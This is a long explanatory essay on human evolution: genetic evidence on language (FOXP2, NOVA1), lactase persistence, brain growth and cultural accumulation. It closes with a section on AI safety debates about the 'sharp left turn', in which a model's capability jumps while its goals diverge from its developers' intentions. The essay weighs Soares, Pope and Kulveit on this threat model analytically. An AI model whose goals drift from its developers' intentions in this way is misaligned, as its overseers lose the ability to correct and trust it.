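The search began with a British family known as KE. Fifteen relatives across three generations had trouble with the rapid mouth movements that fluent speech requires, and with producing and understanding language. In 2001 geneticists, including Fisher, traced the disorder to a one-letter change in a gene called *FOXP2* (Fisher 2019, *Human genetics*). The gene makes a protein that controls other genes, and birds, mice and fish have similar versions.

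In 2002 two teams reported that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee one at two of its building blocks. They also found signs of a selective sweep within the past 200,000 years. In a sweep, a useful variant spreads so fast that it carries neighbouring DNA with it and wipes out most of the variation there. New mutations then arise but remain rare for a long time, so an excess of rare variants can be a sign of recent selection.

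This looked like the kind of change that a late-mutation theory needed. But in 2007 researchers found the same two changes in Neanderthal DNA. The simplest explanation is that both species inherited them from a common ancestor that lived at least 400,000 years ago, which is too early to fit Klein's or Chomsky's dates. Some researchers then suggested that the recent sweep had favoured a nearby stretch of DNA that might regulate the gene.

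The evidence for the sweep had come partly from a sample of only 20 people. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with 53 genomes from around the world and with a larger public dataset. They used Tajima's *D*, a statistic that is negative when a stretch of DNA has more rare variants than expected.

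| Sample of 53 genomes | Tajima's *D* for *FOXP2* | Unusual for that sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | −1.31 | Yes, in the lowest 5% |
| Africans only | −0.57 | No |
| Non-Africans only | −0.66 | No |

The signal seems to have come from mixing the groups, because variants that are common only among Africans look rare in a sample that is three-quarters non-African. In the larger dataset, the part of the gene examined in 2002 still stood out among non-Africans, but a sweep confined to them could not explain an ability that Africans share. The suggested regulatory change does not explain it either. In one group of San people in southern Africa, 43 per cent of copies have the older version, and the San have full language like everyone else.

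Damage to one copy of *FOXP2* can severely disrupt speech, which shows that speech needs the gene to work properly, but not that a change in the gene created speech. The KE mutation is in a different place from the two evolutionary changes. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* found that common variants of the gene did not predict language ability among 812 people.

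Some living people inherited DNA from Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group of hominins, but *FOXP2* lies in one of the largest stretches of the genome where such DNA is scarce. Fisher notes that nobody yet knows what this means.

### NOVA1

The gene *NOVA1* is a better candidate for a change unique to our species, because Neanderthals and Denisovans had the older version. Its protein helps neurons cut and rejoin RNA, the working copies of genes, and the modern version of the protein differs by one amino acid. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, found the modern version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. Knowing how the people with those six sequences speak would be useful, but the samples are anonymous.

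Tajima and colleagues then gave mice the modern version. The mice developed normally, but their cells cut and rejoined the RNA of certain genes differently, and their calls changed both as pups and as adults. This is evidence about making sounds, but it is little evidence about grammar, which mice do not have.

The evidence for selection is also weak. One test barely reached statistical significance, and Tajima and colleagues call the result only suggestive because they had run several tests. Another test put the variant's advantage at about 0.08 per cent. At that rate, the variant would take roughly 280,000 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the gene's copies in a population. If the estimate is roughly right, the *NOVA1* variant spread far too slowly to have caused the surge.

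A third gene, *TKTL1*, shows the risk of calling any change uniquely human. Researchers thought its modern form gave our species more neurons than Neanderthals had. But between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent of living people have the supposed Neanderthal form, according to Tajima and colleagues. Carriers show no obvious differences in brain anatomy, and many have college degrees.

### Language-related DNA in Neanderthals and Denisovans

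Two studies from 2026 suggest that much of the genetic basis of language is older than our species. DeSalle, Lepski and colleagues (2026), in *Natural selection and language genes in humans*, examined more than 100 candidate language genes in humans, Neanderthals, Denisovans and 34 other primates. They found a burst of selection in the common ancestor of the three human groups, further bursts in Neanderthals and Denisovans, and little in our own lineage. If these genes affected only language, Neanderthals should have been under more pressure to talk well than our own ancestors were. It seems more likely that selection favoured some of the genes for other reasons, since most of the genes under selection affect connections between neurons generally.

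*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar and colleagues, 2026) links differences in language ability between living people to stretches of DNA that changed quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before they split from Neanderthals. These stretches make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome and mostly help to control genes. Among 350 American children, a genetic score based on variants elsewhere in the genome explained 3.7 per cent of the differences in how well they repeated sentences. Adding variants from the fast-changing stretches raised this to 7.7 per cent, but those variants did not predict non-verbal IQ. The link with language also appeared, more weakly, in much larger groups.

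Casten and colleagues then scored eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans. In the fast-changing stretches of the genome, they scored about 0.9 standard deviations above average on variants linked to better language. In the rest of the genome, they scored about three standard deviations below average on variants linked to general cognition. Casten and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are unreliable even across different living populations. This gives equal reason to doubt that the first score measures Neanderthals' language ability and that the second measures their intelligence.

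The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel raises another objection in Scientific American's *How did humans evolve language?* These stretches evolved while brains were growing rapidly, so selection may have favoured them for brain growth. Nearly all children also share the changes that made language possible, so those changes need not be the variants that make some children better at language than others.

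Some evidence points to later changes. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* reports selective sweeps in genes linked to language impairment and dyslexia, all after our lineage split from archaic humans. But methods for finding sweeps mostly detect recent ones, and the paper suggests that several changes with small effects were responsible. None of these studies has found a single late mutation that everyone shares and that language depends on.

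### Dating language from the first population split

Geneticists can also date the capacity for language without knowing which genes it needs. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) reason in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* that if all living peoples have this capacity, their last common ancestors probably had it too. If so, it is older than the first lasting split between living populations, which separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else.

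Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies of this split, and the median date was about 135,000 years ago. The studies vary widely, with lower estimates from 53,000 to 178,000 years ago and upper estimates from 110,000 to 210,000. If 135,000 is about right, Klein's mutation came about 85,000 years too late.

This argument assumes that the capacity could not have spread after the split, which is questionable. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, cite growing evidence that our species developed in several groups and in several steps. If those groups kept interbreeding, a useful variant could have arisen in one of them after the split and eventually spread to the others.

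A genetic variant for language could have spread after the estimated split. In a well-mixed population, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 23,000 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of copies of the gene, and about 75,000 years passed between the split and the main spread out of Africa. Spreading through scattered groups would take longer, and the variant would have had to reach the ancestors of people as far away as Australia. So the capacity for language could be somewhat younger than 135,000 years, but an origin 50,000 years ago would leave very little time for it to spread.

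The capacity could also be much older, since the split gives only the latest likely date. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language, and that our common ancestor already had it about half a million years ago. Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall (2013), in *Neanderthal language?*, reply that *FOXP2* affects speech and has little to do with the core of language. They add that Neanderthals lacked the human variants of several other genes that may be involved in language. Both sides are partly guessing, because nobody knows how such variants produce the ability to use language, even in living people.

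| Proposal | Date (years ago) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Klein | 50,000 to 40,000 | Undisputed art and ornaments |
| Berwick and Chomsky | Up to 200,000 | Symbolic behaviour found only in our species |
| Miyagawa and colleagues | At least 135,000 | First split between living populations |
| Dediu and Levinson | About 500,000 | Traits shared with Neanderthals |

Miyagawa and colleagues still think that language triggered modern behaviour, which they say became routine about 100,000 years ago. That leaves a gap of at least 35,000 years, or 1,400 generations, between the capacity for language and its supposed effect. The linguist Riny Huybregts explains such a gap by suggesting that people at first used language only to think. This is possible, but private thought leaves no evidence that could confirm it.

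### One large mutation or several smaller ones

Berwick and Chomsky argue that a short period favours a single mutation, because several would have needed more time. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), de Boer, Thompson and colleagues tested this claim by accepting the theory's other assumptions and calculating what they implied. The theory requires a mutation to occur and then spread through a population of at most about 15,000 breeding individuals.

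Let *s* be a mutation's advantage, so that *s* = 1 means its carriers leave twice as many offspring as other people. The model uses two formulas:

share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least *s* = e^(−30s)

chance that such a mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 1 − e^(−2s/(2+s))

| Advantage | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading to everyone |
|---|---|---|
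| 10% | 1 in 20 | 9% |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 33% |
| 100% | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation with a very large advantage is more likely to spread once it exists, but this hardly makes up for its rarity. De Boer and colleagues also simulated how a population would reach a total advantage of 100 per cent. It practically never did so in one step, and usually took a fairly small number of mutations. In almost every run, at least one of them had an advantage of between 10 and 40 per cent. Several mutations could spread through the population at the same time.

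The number 30 is the weakest part of the model, because it comes from a small set of data on viruses. The data suggested a figure between 37 and 53, but de Boer and colleagues chose a lower one to favour large mutations. It would have to fall to about 7 for even one helpful mutation in 1,000 to double its carriers' number of offspring.

But a mutation for language need not have had such a large advantage, and by the same formula an advantage of 10 per cent is not especially rare. A mutation that helped its first carriers only modestly might still have had enormous effects later, once their descendants had built on it. The model refutes the claim that several mutations would have taken too long, and it makes a single mutation with a very large advantage very unlikely. It does not rule out an ordinary mutation that completed an ability other genes had nearly made possible.

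Berwick and Chomsky also argue that Merge arose in a single step because nobody can have half of it. Martins and Boeckx reply that this does not show how many mutations were needed. An operation can be simple to define even if the brain needs many separate changes to carry it out.

### Gradual and cultural accounts

In gradual accounts, language grew out of older abilities through many useful stages. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, thinks that this took millions of years and that communication was the main purpose of language throughout. *A Gradualist Scenario for Language Evolution* suggests that people with an early grammar might have joined two words into names and insults, such as "rattlesnake" and "cry-baby", and then placed such pairs side by side, as in "come one, come all". Someone who could do only this would still have been much better off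 than someone limited to single words.

Gradual accounts also avoid the problem of a first talker with no one to talk to. De Boer and colleagues find that a mutation is much less likely to spread if it helps only when others have it too. But if a group already shares some words and gestures, someone born with a better ability to learn them can benefit immediately.

Cultural accounts attribute much of the structure of languages to generations of learning and use. *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* supports part of this view with simulations in which genes and language evolved together. Genes adapted to particular features of a language when those features stayed the same, but genes that kept learners flexible did better when the language changed quickly. If real languages changed quickly too, selection could hardly have built their particular rules into the brain, though it could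 still have improved memory or the ability to learn sequences.

The sign language that deaf children created in Nicaragua fits a combination of these accounts. The children brought abilities to it that nobody had taught them, but the language became richer as younger children learned from older ones. De Boer and colleagues also favour an explanation in which genes and culture evolved together.

### What a single trigger would mean for premise 2

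If Merge mainly improved private reasoning, a mutation for it would support the individual-intelligence explanation over the cultural one. But language was part of cumulative culture if it mainly helped people learn from one another, for example by letting a hunter describe a waterhole three days' walk away or a parent warn a child about a plant before the child tasted it. People today use language both to reason and to learn from others, and the genetic evidence does not show which use came first.

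Even if a single mutation produced full language, the first person to have it would still have had to learn skills such as making a spear. But in the earlier model of a growing stock of knowledge, slightly better transmission can be enough to keep the stock growing instead of levelling off. A mutation that made this difference would have been a cause of the surge, although its carriers' descendants would still have had to make the discoveries themselves.

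Premise 2 of the inner-loop account would still hold if a late genetic change for language had triggered the surge. Selection would have acted once, on the ability to use language, and people would then have gained new skills without further selection for each one. If language instead arose through many smaller genetic changes, as seems more likely, selection kept improving people's ability to learn from one another while their know-how was already growing.

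## How culture and genes changed each other

In gene-culture coevolution, a cultural practice alters which genes help people survive and have children, and the genes that spread then affect the practice, for example by making people better at it or more dependent on it. In West Africa, farmers who spoke Kwa languages cleared forest for crops, which brought more mosquitoes and more malaria. Selection then favoured the sickle-cell variant, which protects against malaria (*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*). This case shows how culture affected genes, but it is full coevolution only if the variant also changed how people farmed.

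### Milk

Young mammals digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals make little lactase after weaning. People who keep making it as adults have lactase persistence, which in Europe usually comes from a one-letter change in the DNA near the lactase gene.

People in south-west Asia probably milked sheep and goats by the ninth millennium BC. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed and colleagues (2022) traced the later spread of milk use from 6,899 fat residues in broken pots from 554 sites. Milk fat, which has a distinctive carbon signature, was present in pots from north-western Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC and then across most of Europe as farming spread. The first known person with the genetic variant that lets adults digest lactose lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant became fairly common only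 by about 2000 BC. People had therefore been using milk for more than 4,000 years before many adults could digest lactose.

Evershed's team used DNA from more than 1,700 ancient people to estimate that the lactase persistence variant had an advantage of 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per generation. At 1.4 per cent, the ratio of persistence variants to ordinary ones doubles about every 50 generations, or 1,400 years. *An approximate full-likelihood method for inferring selection and allele frequency trajectories* reports similar estimates of 1.6 and 1.8 per cent. An older estimate of 9 to 19 per cent, cited in *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps*, now looks far too high.

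The timing is less certain. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* detected selection on the variant only in the historical period, not in the Bronze or Iron Age, though a test can easily miss selection on a variant that is still rare. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reported that by about AD 1200, 72 per cent of people in a medieval German sample had lactase persistence, close to today's level.

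Milk use explained the spread of the lactase persistence variant no better than constant selection everywhere did. This counts against the idea that the variant spread because milk is nourishing and people who could digest it fully had more surviving children, since selection should then have been strongest where people used the most milk. In UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers, about 92 per cent of those without lactase persistence mainly use fresh cow's milk anyway. They have about as many children as other people and do not die noticeably younger.

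Evershed and colleagues therefore suggest that milk harmed people without the variant mostly in bad times. In a famine, people who had run out of other food would have drunk more fresh milk, and diarrhoea, which is a nuisance to a healthy adult, can kill a starving one. Infections, which spread more easily in crowded settlements with animals, would also have made diarrhoea more dangerous. They used swings in population as a sign of famine and settlement density as a sign of disease. The ancient DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

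These ratios are less decisive than they seem, because a model of constant selection over thousands of years is easy to improve on. Sunlight also explained the data better than constant selection did, which fits the older theory that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D in the north. But British volunteers with the variant have almost the same vitamin D levels and bone density as those without it, which is evidence against that theory. Famine and disease are the better explanation at present, though the evidence for them is indirect.

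Milk is the standard example of gene-culture coevolution, but the evidence that the gene variant for lactose tolerance changed the culture is weak. In Britain and western France, milk use declined over the millennia in which the variant spread. Callaway (2022) notes in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* that dairying is also widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common. Fermenting milk removes some of its lactose, so it can partly substitute for the variant.

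### Cooking and smaller guts

A much older case concerns the gut, which uses a lot of energy. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a richer diet allowed hominins to have smaller guts, leaving more energy for the brain. Larger brains could then have helped them find better food. Cooking would have helped because it softens food and often makes more of its energy available.

The dates do not fit well with cooking as the original cause of smaller guts. According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, guts had become smaller by about 2 to 1.8 million years ago, whereas the first convincing evidence of cooking is about 780,000 years old. Both dates are uncertain, because earlier fires may have left no clear trace, and guts do not fossilise, so researchers have to infer their size from the shape of the ribs and pelvis. But cutting and pounding food with stone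 tools also reduces the chewing it needs, and hominins were making such tools well before their teeth and guts shrank.

### Brains that store what others know

Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues apply similar reasoning to the brain in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They propose that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. Their model assumes that a larger brain has biological drawbacks but can hold more knowledge, and that this knowledge helps the animal survive or have more offspring.

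In the simulation, each animal is born with a brain of a certain size and learns either alone or from its parent. It may then learn more during a longer youth, alone or by copying successful members of its group. Some animals move to other groups. The survivors reproduce, and their offspring inherit their genes for brain size and learning, with occasional mutations. Group size can change, because knowledge lets the same land support more animals.

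In most runs these variables settle down. Under narrow conditions, however, they can drive one another upwards:

1. Animals copy accurately enough for useful knowledge to build up over generations.
2. The growing stock of knowledge favours brains that hold more and copy better.
3. The knowledge also brings in more food, so groups grow and learners have more individuals to copy.
4. Youth gets longer, which leaves more time for learning, and the stock grows again.

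For brains and knowledge to grow together, copying has to be accurate compared with what an animal could learn alone. Learners also need access to individuals who know different amounts, and knowledge has to be very useful in the local environment. Brains eventually stop growing because large heads are hard to give birth to, though knowledge can go on growing. The process can also reverse, since a species that loses its accurate copying no longer benefits enough from its large brain to maintain it.

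Muthukrishna and his colleagues tested the model by comparing its results with patterns biologists had already found across species. Animals with larger brains tend to innovate more, learn more from others and take longer to mature, and the simulated animals did too. This check is useful, but it cannot easily distinguish the hypothesis from alternatives, because many of the same patterns would appear if brains grew mainly to handle rivals and allies in large groups, or to find scattered food.

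Fossils provide a different but ambiguous test of the model, which predicts larger brains in richer environments. Will and colleagues found that Middle Pleistocene hominins had larger brains in steppe and grassland, where plants grow poorly, and attribute this to the hunting of large grazing animals. The finding fits the model only if steppe counts as a rich environment, which depends on whether the hominins living there could catch those animals.

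### Could copying make intelligence less useful?

Selection for better copying might make other mental abilities less important, because animals that copy have less need to explore and work things out for themselves. For example, a cook who follows the manioc recipe exactly does better than one who reasons about which steps to drop. In *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, Whiten (2017) raised this problem for the related idea that social learning favours general intelligence.

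In the simulation, copying replaces individual learning, but brains still grow because animals that copy well have more to store. This explains larger brains but not better reasoning. The model uses one number for the brain's size, complexity and organisation, so it cannot show whether selection favoured memory, attention to others or logic.

Culture can also make reasoning more valuable by giving people more to reason with. In Derex and Boyd's totem-pole game, reasoning gave people a much bigger advantage over random bots when they played in groups than when they played alone. If Stone Age crafts were similar, good reasoning would have been more useful in groups that knew many techniques. Selection could then have favoured both copying and reasoning, although a computer game played by undergraduates is only weak evidence about hominins.

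### When brains grew

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 studies of how brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size, and found four phases of stasis and change since about 3.2 million years ago. The typical change from one generation to the next was about the same as biologists measure in living animals, so brain growth did not require unusually fast evolution. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel and colleagues (2024) argue that brains also grew within species, and not only because larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones.

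If accumulated knowledge drove brain growth from the beginning, tools should have become more complex as brains grew. That happened after about 600,000 years ago, but brains had started growing long before then, when stone tools took only a few steps to make. Either early culture consisted mostly of things that leave no trace, or something else started the growth and culture contributed to it only later.

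In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) question whether there was steady selection for larger brains. They measured 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones and compared the changes with six models of evolution. They scored the models with Akaike weights, which divide the total support among the models and penalise those with more adjustable parameters.

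| Model, for the lineage leading to us | Main change in braincase shape | Braincase size |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | 96% | 16% |
| Stasis, with fluctuation around a stable average | Under 1% | 84% |
| Steady selection in one direction | 4% | Under 1% |

Drift alone is a strange explanation for why the brain, which uses so much energy, tripled in size. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that culture relaxed the limits on brain size. As Nield (2026) explains in *The Evolution of The Human Skull May Have Been Very Different*, the idea is that once food was more plentiful and easier to eat, a large brain was less of a disadvantage. On this view, culture still helped brains grow, but more by making their energy needs easier to meet than by rewarding cleverness.

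The result is far from conclusive. The lineage leading to us had only six groups of skulls, and the earliest group contained two specimens. A model of steady selection fitted the main changes in shape better before the penalty for complexity was applied. When Hubbe and Harvati left the two earliest specimens out of the Neanderthal lineage, the best models had selection pushing skulls in a particular direction, either in bursts or towards an optimum. They also measured the outside of the skull, which includes features unrelated to the brain. The University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026) stresses that the study does not show selection was unimportant.

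Braincases grew until *Homo heidelbergensis*, which many researchers regard as the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, and shrank again in later *Homo sapiens*. Perhaps people needed to remember less individually once they could rely on specialists. Smaller bodies may also explain the change, but body size is unknown for most of the fossils. Either way, the rapid part of the surge in human capabilities did not depend on braincases continuing to grow.

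### How much faster is culture?

Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, estimated how long humans would have taken to spread over the Earth if they had spread like other mammals. He collected range maps for nearly 6,000 land mammals and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then modelled how the area a group covers rises with its age, number of species and variety of body sizes. Cottier (2026), in *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, reports that, based on these relationships, a typical group would need about 88 million years and some 2,200 species to cover as much land as humans do. Our single species did it in about 300,000 years, roughly 300 times faster.

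The ratio depends on the starting date. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* finds that people began to use a much wider range of African habitats only about 70,000 years ago. The ratio is over 1,200 counting from then, but 44 counting from 2 million years ago, when hominins had already left Africa. The grey wolf, a single species, covers half as much land as humans, so a wide range does not always take tens of millions of years and thousands of species.

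The calculation also attributes everything unusual about human expansion to culture. Alex Mesoudi, whom Cottier interviewed, welcomes the attempt to put a number on culture's effect but says that cooperation, language or individual intellect might have mattered instead, or in combination. The figure is therefore better evidence of how unusual the expansion was than of why it happened.

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the width of pipe stems, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Both kinds of change look faster when measured over short periods, because increases and decreases partly cancel out over long ones. After allowing for this, he found that artefacts typically changed by 42 per cent in 1,000 years and animal bodies by 6 per cent.

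| What the comparison measures | How much faster culture is |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of artefacts and animal bodies, over one year | 1.5 times |
| The same, over 1,000 years | Nearly 6 times |
| Time taken to occupy the present human range | About 300 times |
| Pope's estimate of learning passed on in each generation | About 100,000 times |

No single number describes how much faster culture is. An arrowhead that gets 42 per cent longer is not 42 per cent better, so the artefact figures are a poor measure of accumulated know-how, but they do show that culture is not always dramatically faster. Perreault also points out that archaeologists usually measure recent change over shorter periods, which makes it look faster. Part of the acceleration in the archaeological record may therefore be an effect of measurement, though that can hardly explain the Industrial Revolution.

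### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution (University of Maine, *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*). They reason that culture solves problems sooner than genetic change can, which weakens natural selection. For example, Caesarean sections save mothers whose babies are too large for the birth canal (Starr, 2026, *Human Evolution May Be Undergoing a Major Shift*).

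The claim that culture, rather than genetic selection, solves most new problems is convincing, but it does not mean that selection has stopped. Surgery that saves mothers whose babies are too large to deliver safely also lets genes for large babies become more common. On Île aux Coudres in Quebec, women began having children at younger ages over 140 years, and Starr reports that the change was partly genetic.

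Ancient DNA shows a great deal of selection since farming began. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They tested whether each genetic variant kept becoming more or less common, beyond what migration and population mixing would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted in the last 10,000 years. The variants under selection typically had an advantage or disadvantage of 0.86 per cent.

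Many of these variants affect immunity, and selection on immune traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Plausible reasons are new diets, larger populations and life with animals, all products of culture. *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* reports that Europeans from the Bronze Age onwards also tended to have more copies of starch-digesting genes than ancient hunter-gatherers, though not every comparison was statistically clear. Selection also occurred outside Europe. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) found 31 strong signals across five world regions, many of them shared by more than one region.

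The evidence on mental traits is harder to interpret. In Akbari's data, combinations of variants that predict better cognitive performance today became more common, while those that predict schizophrenia became rarer. But researchers measured the variants' effects in industrial societies, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits selection favoured in the past. A variant that helps a modern pupil finish school might have had a quite different effect on a Bronze Age herder. The variants under the strongest selection were also no more likely than others to affect mental traits.

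### A partial escape from selection

Premise 2 of the inner-loop account, in its amended form, fits the history of milk well. People first learned to keep and milk animals, and the gene for digesting milk in adulthood spread thousands of years later. But selection continued during the surge, changing digestion and immunity and probably making people better at learning from one another. The engineers behind the Moon landings needed no selection for rocketry, but their brains had probably evolved alongside earlier technology.

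According to Premise 3, the surge came too fast for selection to reshape what people want. The taste for alcohol is a possible example of such reshaping. A variant of the gene *ADH1B* that lowers the risk of alcoholism, largely by making drinking unpleasant, had a selective advantage of about 2.3 per cent in Akbari's data. Selection may have favoured the variant for some other effect, such as protection against disease. If selection favoured it because it reduced drinking, then selection was weakening a taste that a cultural invention had made harmful.

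With a 2.3 per cent advantage, the ratio of this variant to the alternative doubles about every 850 years. That was fast enough to matter over the long history of brewing, but not over the few generations since reliable contraception spread. For most of the surge, human behaviour therefore only partly escaped selection, and it escaped to a much greater degree as cultural change sped up.

### Which came first?

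Coevolution also makes it hard to tell from living people what started the process. A trait that made culture possible can look exactly like one that evolved because culture already existed. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a projection that braces the hand against heavy loads. This projection may have allowed hominins to use handaxes, which appeared about 1.75 million years ago, or generations of handaxe use may have favoured it. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem that the present evidence cannot resolve.

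Two-year-olds copy far better than apes do, but most of that ability may also have evolved after their ancestors had begun to depend on know-how. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of explanations of human evolution, classes cumulative culture as an amplifier of change, not the source of its direction. That may be right about how the process began, but culture would still be responsible for most of what followed. Ancient DNA revealed the order of events for milk, but almost none survives from the African Stone Age, when people's ability to learn from one another was evolving.

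## What the cultural explanation does to the argument from evolution to AI

Some AI safety researchers treat human evolution as a preview of how an AI might become dangerous. If accumulated know-how explains most of the rise in human power, human evolution may be a poor guide to AI, because AI systems do not learn or die the way animals do. Writers who agree that culture played a large role still disagree about what this implies for AI.

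### The argument for a sharp left turn

Soares argues by analogy with human brains, which evolved for other purposes but proved capable of rocket engineering. Training an AI means adjusting the numbers inside a model, step by step, so that it scores better on a set of tasks. Soares expects this process to eventually produce a system that masters fields nobody trained it for. He expects its alignment, the match between its goals and its developers' intentions, to fail at about the same time. The sharp left turn is this jump in ability combined with the failure of alignment.

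He also has a reason that does not depend on evolution and could be true even if human history were no guide to AI. A thinker can learn the same lessons about accuracy from many different tasks, because false beliefs lead to failure whatever the thinker wants. Nothing similar pulls a system's goals towards its developers' preferences. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he writes that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions, but not at goals that fit the training cases and diverge from the intended goals elsewhere.

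Soares mentions the objection that human power came simply from the invention of culture, and that nothing inside an existing culture could overtake it in the same way. He does not answer it there. He adds that his argument does not depend on AIs redesigning themselves, since humans outdid other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

### Pope's reply

Pope developed the cultural objection in 2023. He agrees with premise 1 of the inner-loop account, that brains learn far faster than selection changes genes. A brain makes 1.2 billion updates, or small adjustments, in a generation. Assuming that one in 10,000 of these survives in the culture, he estimates that culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

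Pope amends premise 2 as the cultural explanation does, since he thinks capability jumped once death no longer wiped out everything each generation had learned. He accepts premise 3, that capability grew faster than genes changed, but attributes the speed to culture ending this enormous waste of learning. He also accepts premise 4, that human behaviour diverged from fitness, but thinks this happened for reasons specific to evolution.

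He argues that AI training has no such waste to end. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, which keeps what it learns. They start each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent of what the newest one uses, so recovering that computation would hardly matter. By contrast, if 1,000 human generations each learned the same amount and lost it all, keeping everything would have multiplied the stock of knowledge by a thousand.

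Pope concludes that the human jump is no evidence of a coming jump in AI. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he puts this in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps. How much the human case should change that figure depends on how likely the human jump was without such a tendency.

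| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Resulting belief in the tendency |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Pope's answer is close to 100 per cent, because he thinks culture would have caused the jump anyway. Mowshowitz replies that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady gains, everyone would now expect steadier progress from AI, so the jump that did happen must be some evidence that AI's progress will be less steady. The archaeological record supports a figure in the middle. Hominins made stone tools, and may have learned from one another how to make them, for well over a million years before their technology began to improve quickly, so being able to pass on some know-how evidently did not guarantee a jump.

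### What an update measures

Pope's figure of 100,000 measures the effort of learning, not the amount of new knowledge. A child makes tens of millions of updates a year learning to walk, talk and recognise faces, which every earlier child also had to learn. Passing these skills on makes learning somewhat easier for the next child but adds nothing to the culture's stock of knowledge.

Comparing one brain with one step of selection is also arbitrary. A band of 1,000 people makes 1.2 trillion updates in a generation, but a round of selection compares 1,000 lives too and acts on many genes at once. The result depends entirely on the share of updates that survives, which Pope made up as an illustration. At one in a million, culture would be about 1,200 times faster than genes, but it would not advance at all if people lost old techniques as fast as they added new ones.

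That last possibility describes much of prehistory. If one update in 10,000 had been added to a lasting stock of know-how since the first stone tools, that stock should have grown quickly for over three million years. Instead, over the first 2.7 million years, the number of steps in making a tool rose only from 2–4 to 4–7. Measured rates of change are also more modest, with artefacts changing only about six times as fast as animal bodies over 1,000 years.

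None of this saves Soares's analogy, because Pope's argument requires only that a lot of learning is wasted, not an exact figure. But we can't use the arithmetic to predict how large a jump to expect when that waste ends, in humans or anything else.

### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's history. Animals passed things to the next generation long before humans did. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams. Since so many of these channels evolved, Kulveit doubts that evolution left an enormous gain from this kind of transmission untouched. He cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, as a sign that brains could take in large amounts of others' behaviour. This example is weak because apes still copy actions much less well than two-year-old children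 do.

Pope answers that the animal channels are saturated, so they add only a fixed amount. Suppose genes supply 1,000 units of useful information and gain one unit per generation. If a saturated channel always adds 200 units, the total rises from 1,200 to 1,300 over 100 generations, and all of the growth comes from the genes. If the channel instead starts at 200 units and gains ten per generation, the total rises to 2,300. Only a growing channel lets fast learning speed up the growth of the total.

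"Saturated" is probably the wrong word. Chimpanzees in Zambia learned to work a puzzle box that none of them had solved alone, so their capacity to learn from one another was not used up. But Pope's argument doesn't require it to be, because in the simple model of a growing stock, know-how also stops growing when losses equal gains. His distinction between a fixed contribution and a growing one still holds, but he has yet to explain why only humans moved from the first to the second.

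Kulveit suggests that culture was a new search process rather than a greater capacity to pass on information. An idea spreads like a disease if each person who holds it passes it on to more than one other. Once ideas could spread this way, they began to vary and compete across many brains, and the search continued after the people involved died. It found fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. On this view, the ability to pass on information may have improved later, because culture had made it useful.

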